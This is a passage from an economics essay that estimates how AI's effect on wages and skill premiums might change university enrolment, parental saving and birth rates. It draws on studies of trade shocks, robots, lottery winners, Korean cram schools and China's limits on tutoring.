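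The 2017 starting point also matters, because five of the eight years came before ChatGPT. Eckhardt and Goldschlag find that between 2024 and 2025 alone, enrolment tended to grow less in more exposed degrees, though the relationship is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The two analyses give fairly similar results for that year. Goldman's measure is better for testing whether students are avoiding jobs that AI might take, but computer science accounts for so much of the change in enrolment that neither analysis is much evidence about other subjects.

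Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, scores what college courses teach, which avoids guessing which job a student will take. Light extracts tasks such as "analyze data" from course descriptions at 1,019 American colleges and measures exposure by how many of these tasks a language model could speed up. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, enrolment fell by 1.5% for an increase in exposure about the size of the gap between a skilled trade and computer science. The effect is statistically clear but small. It was larger in the most exposed fields at research universities.

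Gallup's survey suggests a stronger response to AI. In the survey, 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major, and 13% said they had already changed. Among students on two-year associate degrees, 19% had changed. But these moves may largely cancel out. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26% of those who switched went into social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology, none of which is obviously protected from AI. Many might also have switched anyway and now give AI as the reason.

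Changing subject makes sense if AI lowers programmers' pay before nurses', but it doesn't help if the reward for every kind of skill disappears. The move from computing to health suggests that students expect some skills to keep paying, and is little evidence of how many would study if none did. The move could even help delay the loss of all rewards for skill. *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions* simulates widespread adoption of AI and finds that new students' freedom to choose another field substantially changes how the economy adjusts.

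Some students are also choosing shorter courses, which cost less and take less time to pay off. Community colleges had 752,000 students on certificate programmes in autumn 2025, 28% more than in 2021. Enrolment in certificates and associate degrees was growing faster than in bachelor's degrees. The growth began before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause.

### What parents say and what they save

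Credit Karma, a personal finance company, and the polling firm Harris surveyed 921 American parents of schoolchildren in April 2026. Credit Karma's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures* reports that 15% of parents said they had cut their saving for college because AI had made them less certain that college would be worth the cost. In response to another question, 27% said they were rethinking how much they needed to save for education, and 24% said they were adjusting their expectations about a four-year college.

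The investment company Fidelity surveyed 2,081 families a month later and found that 84% of parents had started saving for college, up from 74% in 2024 (*More Parents Than Ever are Saving for College*, 2026). It also found that 81% thought a college education was worth its cost, up from 77% in the company's previous survey (Fidelity, 2024).

The two surveys asked different people. Fidelity, which sells college savings accounts, interviewed only families whose children were expected to go to college. Parents who had given up on college because of AI would have dropped out of the sample, and the share of savers among the rest would have risen. Suppose 74 out of 100 families were saving in 2024. If 12 of the 26 who were not saving stopped expecting their children to go, 74 of the remaining 88 would be savers, or 84%. The share could therefore reach its record without any more families starting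 to save. There is no evidence that this happened on such a scale, and the families who remain seem more committed, since 41% plan to pay the whole cost, up from 37% in 2024.

Fidelity's 84% also includes families who have saved any amount, so a parent who halved the monthly payment would count in both that figure and Credit Karma's 15%. Both surveys are compatible with most parents carrying on as before while a minority hold back.

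Saving commits a family to less than enrolling does, because parents can use most of the money for something else. Credit Karma finds that 34% of parents are saving more overall to give their children a financial cushion, and 41% are thinking more seriously about building wealth for the family. We would expect this from parents who take Case B seriously, since money in shares would keep its value for a child who could not earn a good wage. Of the parents who said something was stopping them from making all the financial changes they wanted, 38% were waiting until their child was older and the effect of AI on jobs was clearer.

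Americans' opinions of college have changed much more than their enrolment. Barshay reports that the share who call a college education "very important" fell from 70% in 2013 to 31% in August 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of school-leavers going straight to college fell by only 5 points, and in 2025 it was steady or slightly higher at both rich and poor high schools. Many people may think that college matters less in general but still want their own child to go.

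Plans are a better guide than opinions, though an imperfect one. In Leibing's German surveys, 63% of pupils who said in December of their final school year that they intended to go to university had enrolled a year later. Some of the others were taking time off first. When a parent says a ten-year-old will probably not go to a four-year college, the family still has eight years to change its mind.

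*Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes an experiment at Michigan State University that should provide better evidence. Half of about 3,000 undergraduates will see how exposed different occupations are to AI, and the rest will see the same occupations with no information about AI. The researchers will then follow the students' courses, majors, graduation and jobs in official records until as late as 2036. A survey experiment in Denmark, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, will give young adults either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of AI and jobs. Neither experiment has results yet.

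### Rough amounts for the three cases

Once skill no longer raises pay, families buy education much as they buy travel or music lessons, so how much they buy depends on its price and their income. The figures here use the earlier table's incomes for two working parents and assume university fees of $10,000 a year. In Case A, a year of university costs $50,000 including the student's lost pay, which is 63% of the parents' $80,000 income. In Case B, it costs $20,000, which is everything the parents earn. In Case C, it again costs $20,000, but this is 17% of the parents' $120,000 income, and the student also receives a transfer.

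University attendance should therefore fall least in Case C and most in Case B, unless governments paid the fees or AI tutors made them very low. It might not fall at all in Case C if people with a secure income and little paid work found studying a good way to spend their twenties.

For Case A, the kibbutz estimate of a drop of about a quarter is a reasonable minimum, because American families pay more of the cost of education themselves. A drop of that size would reduce the share of American school-leavers going straight to college from 63% to about 47%. No past case shows how much further the share would fall. A drop of one half, to about 32%, is a plausible upper estimate, but it is a guess about how many families now pay for college mainly because it leads to a higher salary.

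High school would lose fewer pupils. It is free, the law requires part of it, and teenagers would still need somewhere to go during the day. A fall of a few percentage points, similar in size to the kibbutz effect, seems likely in most places. The fall would be larger where AI made manual work more valuable. If unskilled pay rose permanently by 20%, the coal estimate would imply 10–14% fewer high-school pupils, although the weaker response to fracking suggests the drop would be smaller.

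Enrolment would also overstate how much people learned. Light notes that students can now use AI to complete the coursework that used to teach them a skill. Light also finds that by autumn 2025 most courses in a large collection of syllabuses had rules on using AI, but few had moved much of the grade to in-class exams. Students who want a well-paid job still have some reason to do the work themselves, since an employer may eventually notice if they lack the skill. That reason would disappear with the skill premium, so people could spend nearly as many years in education as they do now and learn much less.

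## Estimating how many children families would have

Parents who stop paying for university could put the money towards another child. The earlier model assumes they do, and it gives 3.7 children per couple in Case A, 0.8 in Case B and 8 in Case C. The kibbutz results suggest the figures for Cases A and C are far too high. Past changes in jobs, pay and unearned income are a better guide to how much childbearing would change, though none was nearly as large as the changes in Case B or C.

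### Losing work

Most American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition lost them permanently, which makes them a better guide to AI's effects than workers laid off in a recession. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) compares 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2014 that differed in how many factories they had making goods that China began to export. Imports might also have risen because local industries were already failing, so the paper predicts each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

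The average rise in imports over a decade cut the share of men aged 18–39 in work by about 1.5 percentage points and the share of women by about 0.9. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 fell by 1.5, or 1.8%, from 87.

The effect on births depended heavily on whose jobs disappeared. Autor and colleagues split each area's exposure by the share of men in the affected industries. A shock of the same size falling entirely on men's jobs reduced births by 4.7 per 1,000 women, while one falling entirely on women's jobs raised them by 2.0. Marriage also fell in the first case and rose in the second. These results fit the income and substitution effects described at the start.

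AI threatens office jobs that employ many women, so it may affect men and women more evenly than imports did. Averaging the two estimates gives a fall of about 1.3 births per 1,000 women, or 1.5%, for a shock that affects both sexes equally. This supports the prediction that births would fall in Case B, but it is little evidence of how far, because the imports put roughly one young adult in eighty out of work, while Case B cuts everyone's pay by at least three-quarters.

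Industrial robots have had a less clear effect on the number of births. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) follows 741 American areas from 2005 to 2016. In areas where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference, births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, leaving the total about the same. Divorce rose by 9% and cohabitation by 10%. Men lost more pay than women, which the researchers think made men less attractive as husbands.

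If births within marriage fell again, births outside marriage might not rise enough to make up for it. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that some of the births that offset the earlier fall were to teenagers in disadvantaged groups, and far fewer teenagers now have children. The American teenage birth rate has dropped by about 70% since the early 1990s, according to Kearney and Levine.

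Robots have had small and uneven effects on fertility in Europe. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) covers regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK. Total fertility fell detectably only in Italy, though that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Each additional robot per 10,000 workers lowered the rate by 0.0012 children per woman, so 50 more would lower it by 0.06. In Germany, robots reduced births in regions with few highly educated people. The estimated effect shrinks as education rises and disappears when about a third of the population is highly educated.

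This is somewhat reassuring only if education continues to protect people from automation. Robots replaced routine factory work but left graduates with good jobs, some of them newly created. In China, exposure to robots reduced the number of children by about 1% and increased the time families spent on their children's education by 10% (*How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*). Those parents could still hope that schooling would lead their children to jobs robots couldn't do, but it would not in any of our three cases.

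### Higher pay for men without degrees

If AI did office work cheaply but could not lay bricks or repair pipes, it might raise manual workers' pay. The fracking boom similarly raised pay for men without degrees. Kearney and Wilson (2017), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, compare about 2,000 American areas between 1997 and 2012. They predict drilling from the location of oil- and gas-bearing rock, because actual drilling might depend on local conditions that also affect births.

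Kearney and Wilson's estimates imply that in the most heavily drilled areas, pay for men without degrees rose by a little over 2% in the peak years and births rose by about 3%, or 3.0–3.6 per 1,000 women aged 18–34. Births increased both inside and outside marriage, but marriage did not become more common. During the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, by contrast, higher pay led to more marriages and fewer births outside marriage. Kearney and Wilson suggest that couples in the 2000s no longer saw marriage as a condition for having a child.

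Kearney and Wilson also calculate how births would respond if the whole effect came through earnings. A 10% rise in earnings would then raise births by about 12% in the fracking areas, compared with 7.5% among married women in the coal areas. These figures probably overstate the effect of wages. Fracking also brought landowners royalties and raised some women's pay, and a boom may lead couples to have a child sooner without having more children overall. When Kearney and Wilson let each area follow its own trend, the rise in births to married women becomes much smaller and the rise in births to unmarried women disappears. They prefer the version without local trends, because the trends can absorb part of the boom's real effect.

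In the basic version of Case A, unskilled pay stays the same and these extra births do not occur. They are more likely if robots remain expensive and building firms compete for bricklayers.

### Money that does not come from work

Lottery wins come closest to showing a pure income effect, since a prize changes neither a person's wage nor the value of schooling. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) uses three Swedish lotteries and follows players aged 18–44 for up to ten years. The study compares only people who had the same chance of winning a given amount, so only luck determines which of them won large prizes.

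Cesarini and colleagues find that a lottery prize of one million kronor, about $140,000 after tax, led to 0.033 more children per winner over ten years. Male winners had 0.056 more, a rise of 14%. The increase for women was smaller, and both it and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. They also combine these results with those of other lottery studies and find strong evidence that unearned wealth increases births. Earlier American studies of lottery winners' families include those by Bulman, Goodman and Isen and by Golosov and colleagues.

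The table below applies the 0.033 figure to the couples in the earlier example. The calculation adds up forty years of gained or lost income, discounted at 2% a year, the rate Cesarini and colleagues use for prizes paid in instalments. It assumes that births change in proportion to this total.

| | Change in yearly income | Value over 40 years | Change in births per couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduates, Case A | −$30,200 | −$826,000 | −0.19 |
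| Two school-leavers, Case A | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Two graduates, Case B | −$90,200 | −$2,467,000 | −0.58 |
| Two school-leavers, Case B | −$60,000 | −$1,641,000 | −0.39 |
| Two graduates, Case C | +$9,800 | +$268,000 | +0.06 |
| Two school-leavers, Case C | +$40,000 | +$1,094,000 | +0.26 |

These rough estimates cover only income effects. The margin of error around 0.033 runs from about zero to twice that figure. Many of the lottery players had already finished having children, so a couple in their twenties might respond more strongly. Losing $60,000 a year could also matter more than gaining it, because a couple can ignore a windfall but would still have to pay rent after a loss. The evidence from mining booms also suggests a larger effect, with a 10% pay cut for the two graduates reducing births by 7.5–12%, compared with about 4.5% on the lottery estimate.

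A public transfer may raise births less than lottery wins did, partly because some of the extra births among winners came through marriage. Unmarried men who won a million kronor were 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that more marriages and fewer divorces together account for 20–40% of the rise in men's births. A lottery win gives a man a financial advantage over other men that he would not gain if every adult received the same $50,000.

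### Paying per adult or per child

Alaska pays an annual dividend from its oil wealth to nearly every resident, including children, so each additional child brings the family another payment. If the dividend were $1,500 a year, a child would bring in $27,000 by age eighteen. A transfer paid only to adults, as in Case C, gives a couple the same amount however many children they have.

In the earlier model, a payment per adult raises the couple's full income and a payment per child lowers the full price of a child. If the government pays a tenth of that price for every child and spending on schooling doesn't change, births rise by 11%, from 1.6 to about 1.8 per couple. If it instead divides the same total equally among adults, income and births both rise by 2.6%. The payment per child has a larger effect because parents can collect it only by having a child, while they spend only 23% of any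 extra income on children.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Family Policies* (Zhou, 2025) estimates the size of this effect with a much more detailed model of the American economy and checks the model against evidence from the Alaska dividend and other policies. In the model, a $30,000 payment for each birth raises fertility from 1.92 to 2.0 children per woman, at a cost of about 1% of GDP. Parents with less human capital respond most. The average skill of the next generation falls, partly because parents with more children invest less in each.

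A government in Case C could afford far more. Paying $10,000 a year until each child turned eighteen would total $180,000, six times Zhou's bonus, and scaling up his result would give about 0.5 extra births per woman. The kibbutz evidence suggests the response levels off well below that, since even the largest estimate from it would add only 0.35 births to the current American rate.

Zhou's result also allows a rough estimate of how saving school fees in Case A would affect births. Four years of fees at $10,000 a year come to $40,000 per child, and saving that would add about 0.1 births if parents responded as they do to a bonus paid at birth. They would probably respond less, because the fees are eighteen years away. Parents who now pay for tutors or for a house near a good school could save much more, but only if competition for places at the best schools also eased.

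### Cheaper time and automated housework

When wages fall, a parent gives up less income by spending a year at home with a baby. Births rose after Chinese imports hurt women's jobs, which suggests that this affects how many children people have. But in Germany, France and Italy, Matysiak and colleagues find that robots reduced births more in regions where manufacturing had employed relatively many women. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that women who left the factories ended up in insecure service jobs.

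Both results can be true. A woman who loses her job while her husband keeps a good one has more time for children and enough money to raise them. If the couple needs two salaries to pay the rent, her job loss may rule out another child. Matysiak and colleagues cite a review that found women no longer use unemployment as a chance to have children in the Nordic countries, where the sexes are more equal, or in southern Europe, where men's jobs are also unstable. Giving up less pay to care for children is therefore most likely to raise births in Case C, where the transfer pays the rent. In Case B it would offset only part of the fall in births.

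AI could also reduce the time it takes to raise children. Adserà describes a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated how much of 17 domestic tasks machines could do within ten years. On average, they estimated that machines could do 39% of the work, measured by the time people spend on it, with 44% for housework and 28% for care. This forecast is not strong evidence, and it covers only what would be technically possible. Parents might not want a machine to look after a baby, even if they would let it do the laundry.

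If machines took over 28% of the time each child requires, the model would give 1.96 births per couple today, up from 1.6. In Cases B and C, the same saving would raise births by only 4%, because parents in those cases give up little pay when they stay at home. The calculation counts time only as lost earnings, but a machine that looked after children at night would also reduce the tiredness that seems to have limited family size in the kibbutz.

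People may also use the time for something else. Adserà cites research showing that household appliances cut housework in the twentieth century and helped more women take jobs. In Cases B and C, people would have less reason to spend the hours that machines freed on paid work, but they would still want some of them for leisure.

In *The Downside of Fertility*, Goldin (2025) gives a reason why housework might matter more than the model implies. Women gained education, careers and control over childbearing, but many men still left most of the work at home to their wives. Some women with careers responded by having fewer children or none, and others waited too long to have them. Machines that did the housework would ease this conflict between careers and children without requiring men to change. A fall in the value of careers would also ease it, but few women would welcome that.

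### Waiting, and how it becomes fewer children

Because having a child is irreversible, a couple who don't know whether they will have an income in five years may want to wait until they find out. But waiting leaves them fewer years to conceive, and they may separate or get used to life as it is. Suppose 100 couples put off a second child for three years. If 5% separate, 8% of the rest can no longer conceive and 10% of those remaining change their minds, about 79 have the child. These percentages are invented, but they show how several small risks can add up to about a fifth fewer second children, even though none of the couples decided at the start to stop at one.

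Couples make up some of the births they postpone during a recession, but they may be less likely to do so when the labour market changes permanently. Matysiak and colleagues describe work by the demographer Nathan Seltzer, who found that forecasts based on the business cycle predicted the drop in American births during the Great Recession well, but also a recovery that never came. Unemployment fell, but many displaced workers had moved into worse jobs. Seltzer used births in 381 metropolitan areas from 1991 to 2014. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he also found that the number of manufacturing businesses was linked to fertility even after he adjusted for education and marriage.

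The European robot study also suggests that some postponed births never happen. In Germany's most industrial regions, births fell mainly among women in their twenties. Matysiak and colleagues find no clear evidence that women made up for these births at later ages, except in regions with many jobs in technology and other knowledge-intensive sectors.

*Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing* (Costanzo, 2025) studies how robots affected the timing of births in 59 regions of seven European countries from 2000 to 2021. Robots had no overall effect on women's average age at first birth. As robot use increased, women had their first child earlier in regions where many women had low or high levels of education, and later in regions where many had a middle level. Total fertility stayed broadly stable in all three types of region. Robots mostly replace routine jobs that need a middle level of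 education, so the women who waited were probably those whose job prospects had worsened.

In Costanzo's model, a woman who expects her pay to rise has a child soon, because time off would cost her more in lost pay later, while a woman who expects her pay to fall waits until time off costs less. These expectations account for most of the simulated change in timing, and uncertainty accounts for very little. Among women with medium or high education, later births are also associated with more childlessness.

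If he is right, AI could put graduates in the same position that robots put clerks and machine operators in. A 28-year-old lawyer who expected her salary to collapse in ten years would have a financial reason to work now and have children at 38, when she might no longer be able to. In all three cases, births among graduates would then fall before their wages did. But the regional data do not show which women waited, so the link between a woman's own prospects and her decision comes from the model.

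Surveys that ask people whether AI has put them off having children are a weak test of how it would affect family size. Naming AI in the question can prompt people to give it as a reason, and some of them may never have wanted children. Worry about AI and not wanting children could also be correlated because both are more common in one age group. Even sincere plans are unreliable, as with the German pupils who intended to go to university but had not enrolled a year later. A better test would give randomly chosen young adults different information about AI and jobs, as the Michigan State experiment does for students, and then count their children ten or fifteen years later.

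### Whether money is the main influence

All these estimates assume that money, time or risk keeps people from having more children. Kearney and Levine dispute this for the recent decline in births in rich countries. They review the evidence on incomes, the costs of children, housing, women's pay and family policy, and conclude that changes in these are not the main reason for the decline. In their account, each generation has grown up with different expectations about work, parenting and leisure, and with more attractive ways to spend its time and money. They call the result "shifting priorities", and doubt that modest cash payments would change birth rates much.

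Their argument is compatible with the lottery results, because money can raise births a little even if it wasn't the reason they fell. Spending $140,000 for 0.033 more children is also a very expensive way to increase births. Their argument should make us doubt any forecast that removing the skill premium would return families to their 1960 size.

The argument's implications for changes as large as Cases B and C are less clear. Kearney and Levine think births could rise if the wider social and economic environment made parenthood more appealing. A career is one of the things people now weigh against having children, and in Case C most careers would pay little. Some people might look for purpose in a family instead, while others might prefer to travel or enjoy entertainment that AI had made cheaper and better. Expectations that took several generations to form could also take several to change,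 so the first adults to live in Case C might behave much as people do now.

Recent American data support part of this account. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, published by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, use a national survey to compare women of different generations at the same age. They find that the desire to have children fell dramatically, but only in Generation Z, whose oldest members were born in the late 1990s. American births had been falling since 2007, when those women were still children, so a loss of desire cannot explain the first years of the decline. Some of these women may also still change their minds.

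Bradley and colleagues also find that medical difficulty in having children has increased in every generation since the baby boomers. A transfer helps a couple with such difficulties only if it pays for treatment. Adserà notes that clinics already use AI to choose embryos and plan fertility treatment, which could raise success rates, though mainly for people who can afford it. Better treatment would also make delaying having children less risky.

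### Rough sizes for the three cases

In Case A, the loss of income would reduce births by about 0.2 per graduate couple and would not affect other couples. If half of all couples were graduates, the average would fall by 0.1. Savings on school fees might raise it by as much as 0.1, and it might rise a little more because parents would give up less pay when they spent time on children. The average could rise or fall overall, but the change would probably be small.

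For Case B, the lottery estimate gives a rate of about 1.0 to 1.2. The model gives 0.8, and the mining booms suggest the lottery figures may be too cautious. South Korea's rate was slightly below 0.8 in 2024. If prices fell by 60%, a couple's $20,000 would buy what $50,000 buys now. The lottery estimate would then give 1.2 to 1.4, while the model would leave births where they are.

For Case C with payments only to adults, the income effect adds 0.06 to 0.26 births. Parents would also lose less pay by spending time on children. This might add up to about half of the largest kibbutz effect, since parents would still have to pay for what their children need. If the government covered those costs too, the full kibbutz range of 0.05 to 0.35 could apply on top of the income effect. Kearney and Levine's argument supports the lower end of both ranges.

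| Situation | Births per woman (1.57 today) | Confidence in the direction | Confidence in the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of waiting before wages settle | A few percent lower, with only some of the births made up later | Moderate | Low |
| Case A | 1.5–1.7 | Low: could rise or fall | Moderate that the change is small |
| Case B, prices unchanged | 0.8–1.2 | Fairly high: falls | Low |
| Case B, prices 60% lower | 1.2–1.6 | Moderate: falls or stays the same | Low |
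| Case C, payments to adults only | 1.6–2.0 | Moderate: rises | Low |
| Case C, children's costs also covered | 1.7–2.2 | Fairly high: rises | Low |

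## Allowing for competition between parents over schooling

The estimates so far assume that parents spend less on schooling when it adds less to pay. That may be wrong where parents are paying to raise their child's rank among other pupils. A selective university has a fixed number of places, so better marks get a pupil in only if other applicants improve by less. If one family stops paying for tutors while others continue, its child will fall behind, even if all the families would be better off stopping together. Spending on rank could therefore stay high after the average return to schooling has fallen.

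### A simple contest

Suppose k families compete for one prize worth V, such as a university place that leads to a well-paid job. Each family's chance of winning equals its share of everything the families spend. If one family spends x and each of the others spends y, its expected gain is

V × x/(x + (k − 1)y) − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (k − 1)y/(x + (k − 1)y)², and the family keeps spending until V times that increase equals one dollar. If the families are all alike, x equals y, and each spends

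x = V(k − 1)/k²

Two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything, so they waste a total of 50, half the value of the prize. Ten rivals spend 9 each and waste a total of 90.

Spending is proportional to the prize, V, so it falls to zero if the prize does. In Case A every job pays $40,000, so there is no wage prize. But AI might leave a few jobs that still pay well, and families could then spend more on competing even as the average return fell. In the first worked example, a graduate earns $15,100 a year more than a school-leaver. If two families compete for each graduate job, each family spends a quarter of that, or $3,775 for every year of the child's career. Now suppose wages fall to $10,000, as in Case B, except that one job in ten still pays $55,100. The average gain per family drops from $7,550 a year to $4,510.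 But the prize triples to $45,100, and the ten families competing for it spend $4,059 each.

Two parents living on $20,000 could hardly pay that, so mostly families with capital would compete. Competition would also be milder in Case C, because the losers would still have $60,000 a year including the transfer. Under the earlier model's logarithmic satisfaction function, winning is worth about a third as much in Case C as in Case B.

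This affects births because spending to protect a child's rank makes each child more expensive. The earlier model's figure of 3.7 children per couple in Case A depended on parents no longer paying for schooling. If they kept spending half as much as they do now to protect their child's rank, the figure would be 2.2. If they kept spending the full amount, it would stay at 1.6.

But competition does not always make families smaller. *The Confucian Fertility Paradox* argues that China's imperial examinations rewarded having many sons, because one of them might pass, while modern exams that rank all pupils together reward concentrating resources on one or two children.

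### Inequality and parents' effort

The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue that the size of the reward for success explains much of how people bring up their children. They classify parents by the five qualities they most want in a child, chosen from a list of ten. Parents who choose obedience are "authoritarian", those who choose hard work but not obedience are "authoritative", and those who choose independence or imagination but neither obedience nor hard work are "permissive". Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify Chinese mothers the same way in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*.

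Doepke and Zilibotti find that permissive parents are more common in countries with fairly equal incomes, such as Sweden, and that parents who stress hard work are more common in unequal ones, such as the United States and China. In their account, parents push children harder when success at school makes a large difference to how the children will live, so inequality alone is not enough to make parents push harder. In Case B, the owners of capital would live far better than everyone else, but children would not gain capital by doing well at school.

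Parents also compete by spending time on their children. In 2010 the economists Garey and Valerie Ramey pointed out that American parents had been spending much more time on childcare since the mid-1990s. The increase was largest among graduates, even though their time had become more valuable at work. The Rameys attributed it to a surge in college applicants, which led parents to spend more time preparing their children for admission. As evidence, they compared the US with Canada, where getting into university is less competitive and educated parents' childcare time had not risen in the same way. Two countries are a small sample, and ideas about good parenting may have changed more in one than in the other.

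Some evidence links competition between parents over schooling to smaller families. *Policy concerns in an era of low fertility* (Mahler, Tertilt and Yum, 2025) finds lower birth rates in countries and American regions where parents have stronger reasons to compare their children with others, as measured by exposure to social media, competition for college places and how intensive parenting is. This does not show that competition causes low fertility, because parents with one child also have more time and money for that child.

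### South Korea's spending on rank

About three-quarters of South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, many of them at cram schools called hagwons. Families spend an average of 9.2% of their income on each child's education, although most children attend public schools. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) models how this spending affects births. In a 2023 draft, Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that private returns to education are low in South Korea by international standards, so wages alone do not easily explain why parents spend so much.

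Parents in the model get satisfaction from their n children equal to

ϕ(n) × ln(h′ − χh̃′)

Here ϕ(n) rises with the number of children, h′ is each child's skill as an adult, and h̃′ is the average skill of the top 15% of that generation. χ (chi) measures how much parents care about how their children compare with that average. When other people's children become more skilled, the term in brackets shrinks, and parents get more satisfaction from each extra unit of their own child's skill. They respond by spending more, which puts pressure on other parents to do the same.

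Kim and colleagues use curfews on hagwons to estimate how strong this pressure is. Between 2009 and 2015, some provinces made hagwons close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. This mainly reduced spending by richer families, because few poorer pupils attended so late. Poorer families then spent less too. When the richest 15% cut their spending by 10%, the share of household spending that poorer families put into private education fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6%. Kim and colleagues choose χ mainly to reproduce a slightly smaller effect, and set the other parameters to match South Korean data on family size, income and education spending.

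Setting χ to zero raises births in the model by 28%, from 1.92 to 2.45 per woman. Education spending per child, as a share of income, falls by 38% in the richest fifth of families and 63% in the poorest. Childlessness in the poorest fifth falls from 5.2% to 0.2%.

These results depend heavily on the curfew estimate, which is no longer statistically significant after controlling for changes that affected all provinces in the same year. The 1.92 figure is also completed fertility for women born in 1970–75, who had about twice as many children as the current yearly rate implies. A 28% rise from a rate of 0.9 would reach only 1.15.

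AI might not stop parents from comparing their children. In the model, h′ stands for both a child's skill and the child's wage. Equal wages would leave parents nothing to compete over if they compare wages, but they could keep competing if they compare exam results or the names of universities.

Kim and colleagues also try a version in which parents care about getting their children into university. In that version, a 20% tax on private education barely changes births, which go from 1.90 to 1.88. In the main version, the same tax raises them from 1.92 to 2.01. The tax eases the competition but makes each family's tutoring more expensive, and in the university version these effects roughly cancel. A government that restricts tutoring without adding university places might therefore not raise births.

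### China's limits on tutoring

China tried something close to this in July 2021. It banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects for pupils in grades 1 to 9, stopped tutoring companies from teaching those subjects at weekends and in school holidays, and limited homework. Senior high schools were largely exempt. Ding, Lei and colleagues report in *When the Load Lightens* that the number of tutoring institutions had fallen by 84% by the end of the first term.

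Researchers disagree about what families did next. Ding and colleagues use a national survey to compare junior high pupils, whom the policy covered, with senior high pupils. By 2022 the policy had reduced junior high pupils' tutoring by almost an hour a week and their families' spending on it by 835 yuan a year (about $120), or 40%. Families did not spend the money on other education or other purchases, and seem to have saved it for their children.

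Liu and colleagues find the opposite. They surveyed about 10,000 mothers online in late 2023 and asked them to recall each year since 2019. They measured how strict enforcement was in each city by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned measures such as inspections and blacklists. Families in cities with stricter enforcement spent 18–62% more on tutoring than those in the least strict cities, mostly because more of them hired individual tutors. The poorest quarter of families did not increase their spending, and their children fell in the class rankings, although these parents spent more time helping with homework.

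The evidence for a fall in spending is stronger, at least for the first year. Officials may have carried out more inspections in cities where parents were already turning to private tutors, which would make enforcement look like the cause of the extra spending. Liu and colleagues also find higher spending when they compare younger pupils with senior high pupils, but they have only about 85 observations of senior high pupils from before the policy. Ding and colleagues have better data for this comparison, but their figures stop in 2022, and families may have needed more than a year to find tutors.

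Richer families seem to have kept paying for tutoring. Pang, Xue and Xiao (2024), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, find that academic tutoring fell among families of low and middle social status but did not change significantly among those of high status. A household survey reported in Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) found less academic tutoring overall, while high-income families paid for expensive underground lessons. *Parental heuristics and demand for private tutoring* (2025) also describes parents who paid higher prices for tutoring through hidden channels. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs*, parents also needed extensive connections to find a tutor at all.

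An industry report cited in Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets* (2026) found that families were spending as much on education as before, but more of it on home learning. Sales of learning tablets and similar devices doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. School closures during the pandemic probably account for part of that growth.

No good study yet shows how the limits affected births. Ding and colleagues cite 2025 research by Meng and co-authors that links the ban to a rise in the number of children people intended to have. China still had only 7.92 million births in 2025, less than a third of the 1987 peak, according to *Educational competition and reduced family size in China* (Lu, Wei and Fan, 2026). The pandemic and other changes also affected births, so the low total does not prove that the policy failed. Lu and colleagues find that pupils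 whose school had a tutoring centre within 800 metres had 0.04 fewer younger siblings than similar pupils elsewhere. They present this only as a correlation, because parents who care most about education may choose both smaller families and schools near tutors.

The tutoring limits were never likely to have a large effect on births, because they saved only 835 yuan a year, or about $1,100 over nine years of school. SCCEI's *The High Cost of Education in China* puts families' education spending at 17% of their income, mostly on in-school costs, which the limits did not reduce.

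### Whether the contest would end or move

China restricted tutoring, but a place at a good university remained as valuable as before. AI would leave parents free to hire tutors but might remove the reward for winning such a place. The hidden tutoring in China is therefore good evidence that families find other ways to compete while the reward lasts, but weak evidence of what they would do without it.

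The argument that the contest would end starts from the formula, in which parents spend nothing if there is no prize. Parents who dislike the pressure would have little reason to keep competing once graduates and school-leavers earned the same. The Chinese evidence gives this some support, because many families kept the money when tutoring became harder for everyone to buy. If the contest ended, families could afford more children, and the effect would be largest where they now spend the most on rank. If American parents competed as hard as South Korean parents and then stopped completely, the American fertility rate would rise 28%, from 1.57 to 2.0. American parents spend less on tutoring, so the true effect should be smaller.

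Parents would also have to want more children. When China allowed all couples a second child in 2016, births rose almost entirely among women who already wanted one, according to VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline*.

Competition between parents might shift to whatever stays scarce, because AI cannot make everything plentiful. Land in good locations would still be scarce, and so would jobs that the law or customers reserve for people. With hundreds of applicants for each job, employers might favour those with a degree even if the work did not require one. They might also favour people they knew. In the Taipei Times (2025), the economist Nancy Qian argues that competition for good jobs is what lowers fertility in China, and that parents would spend childcare subsidies on the same competition over education. Parents in Case C might spend their transfers the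 same way.

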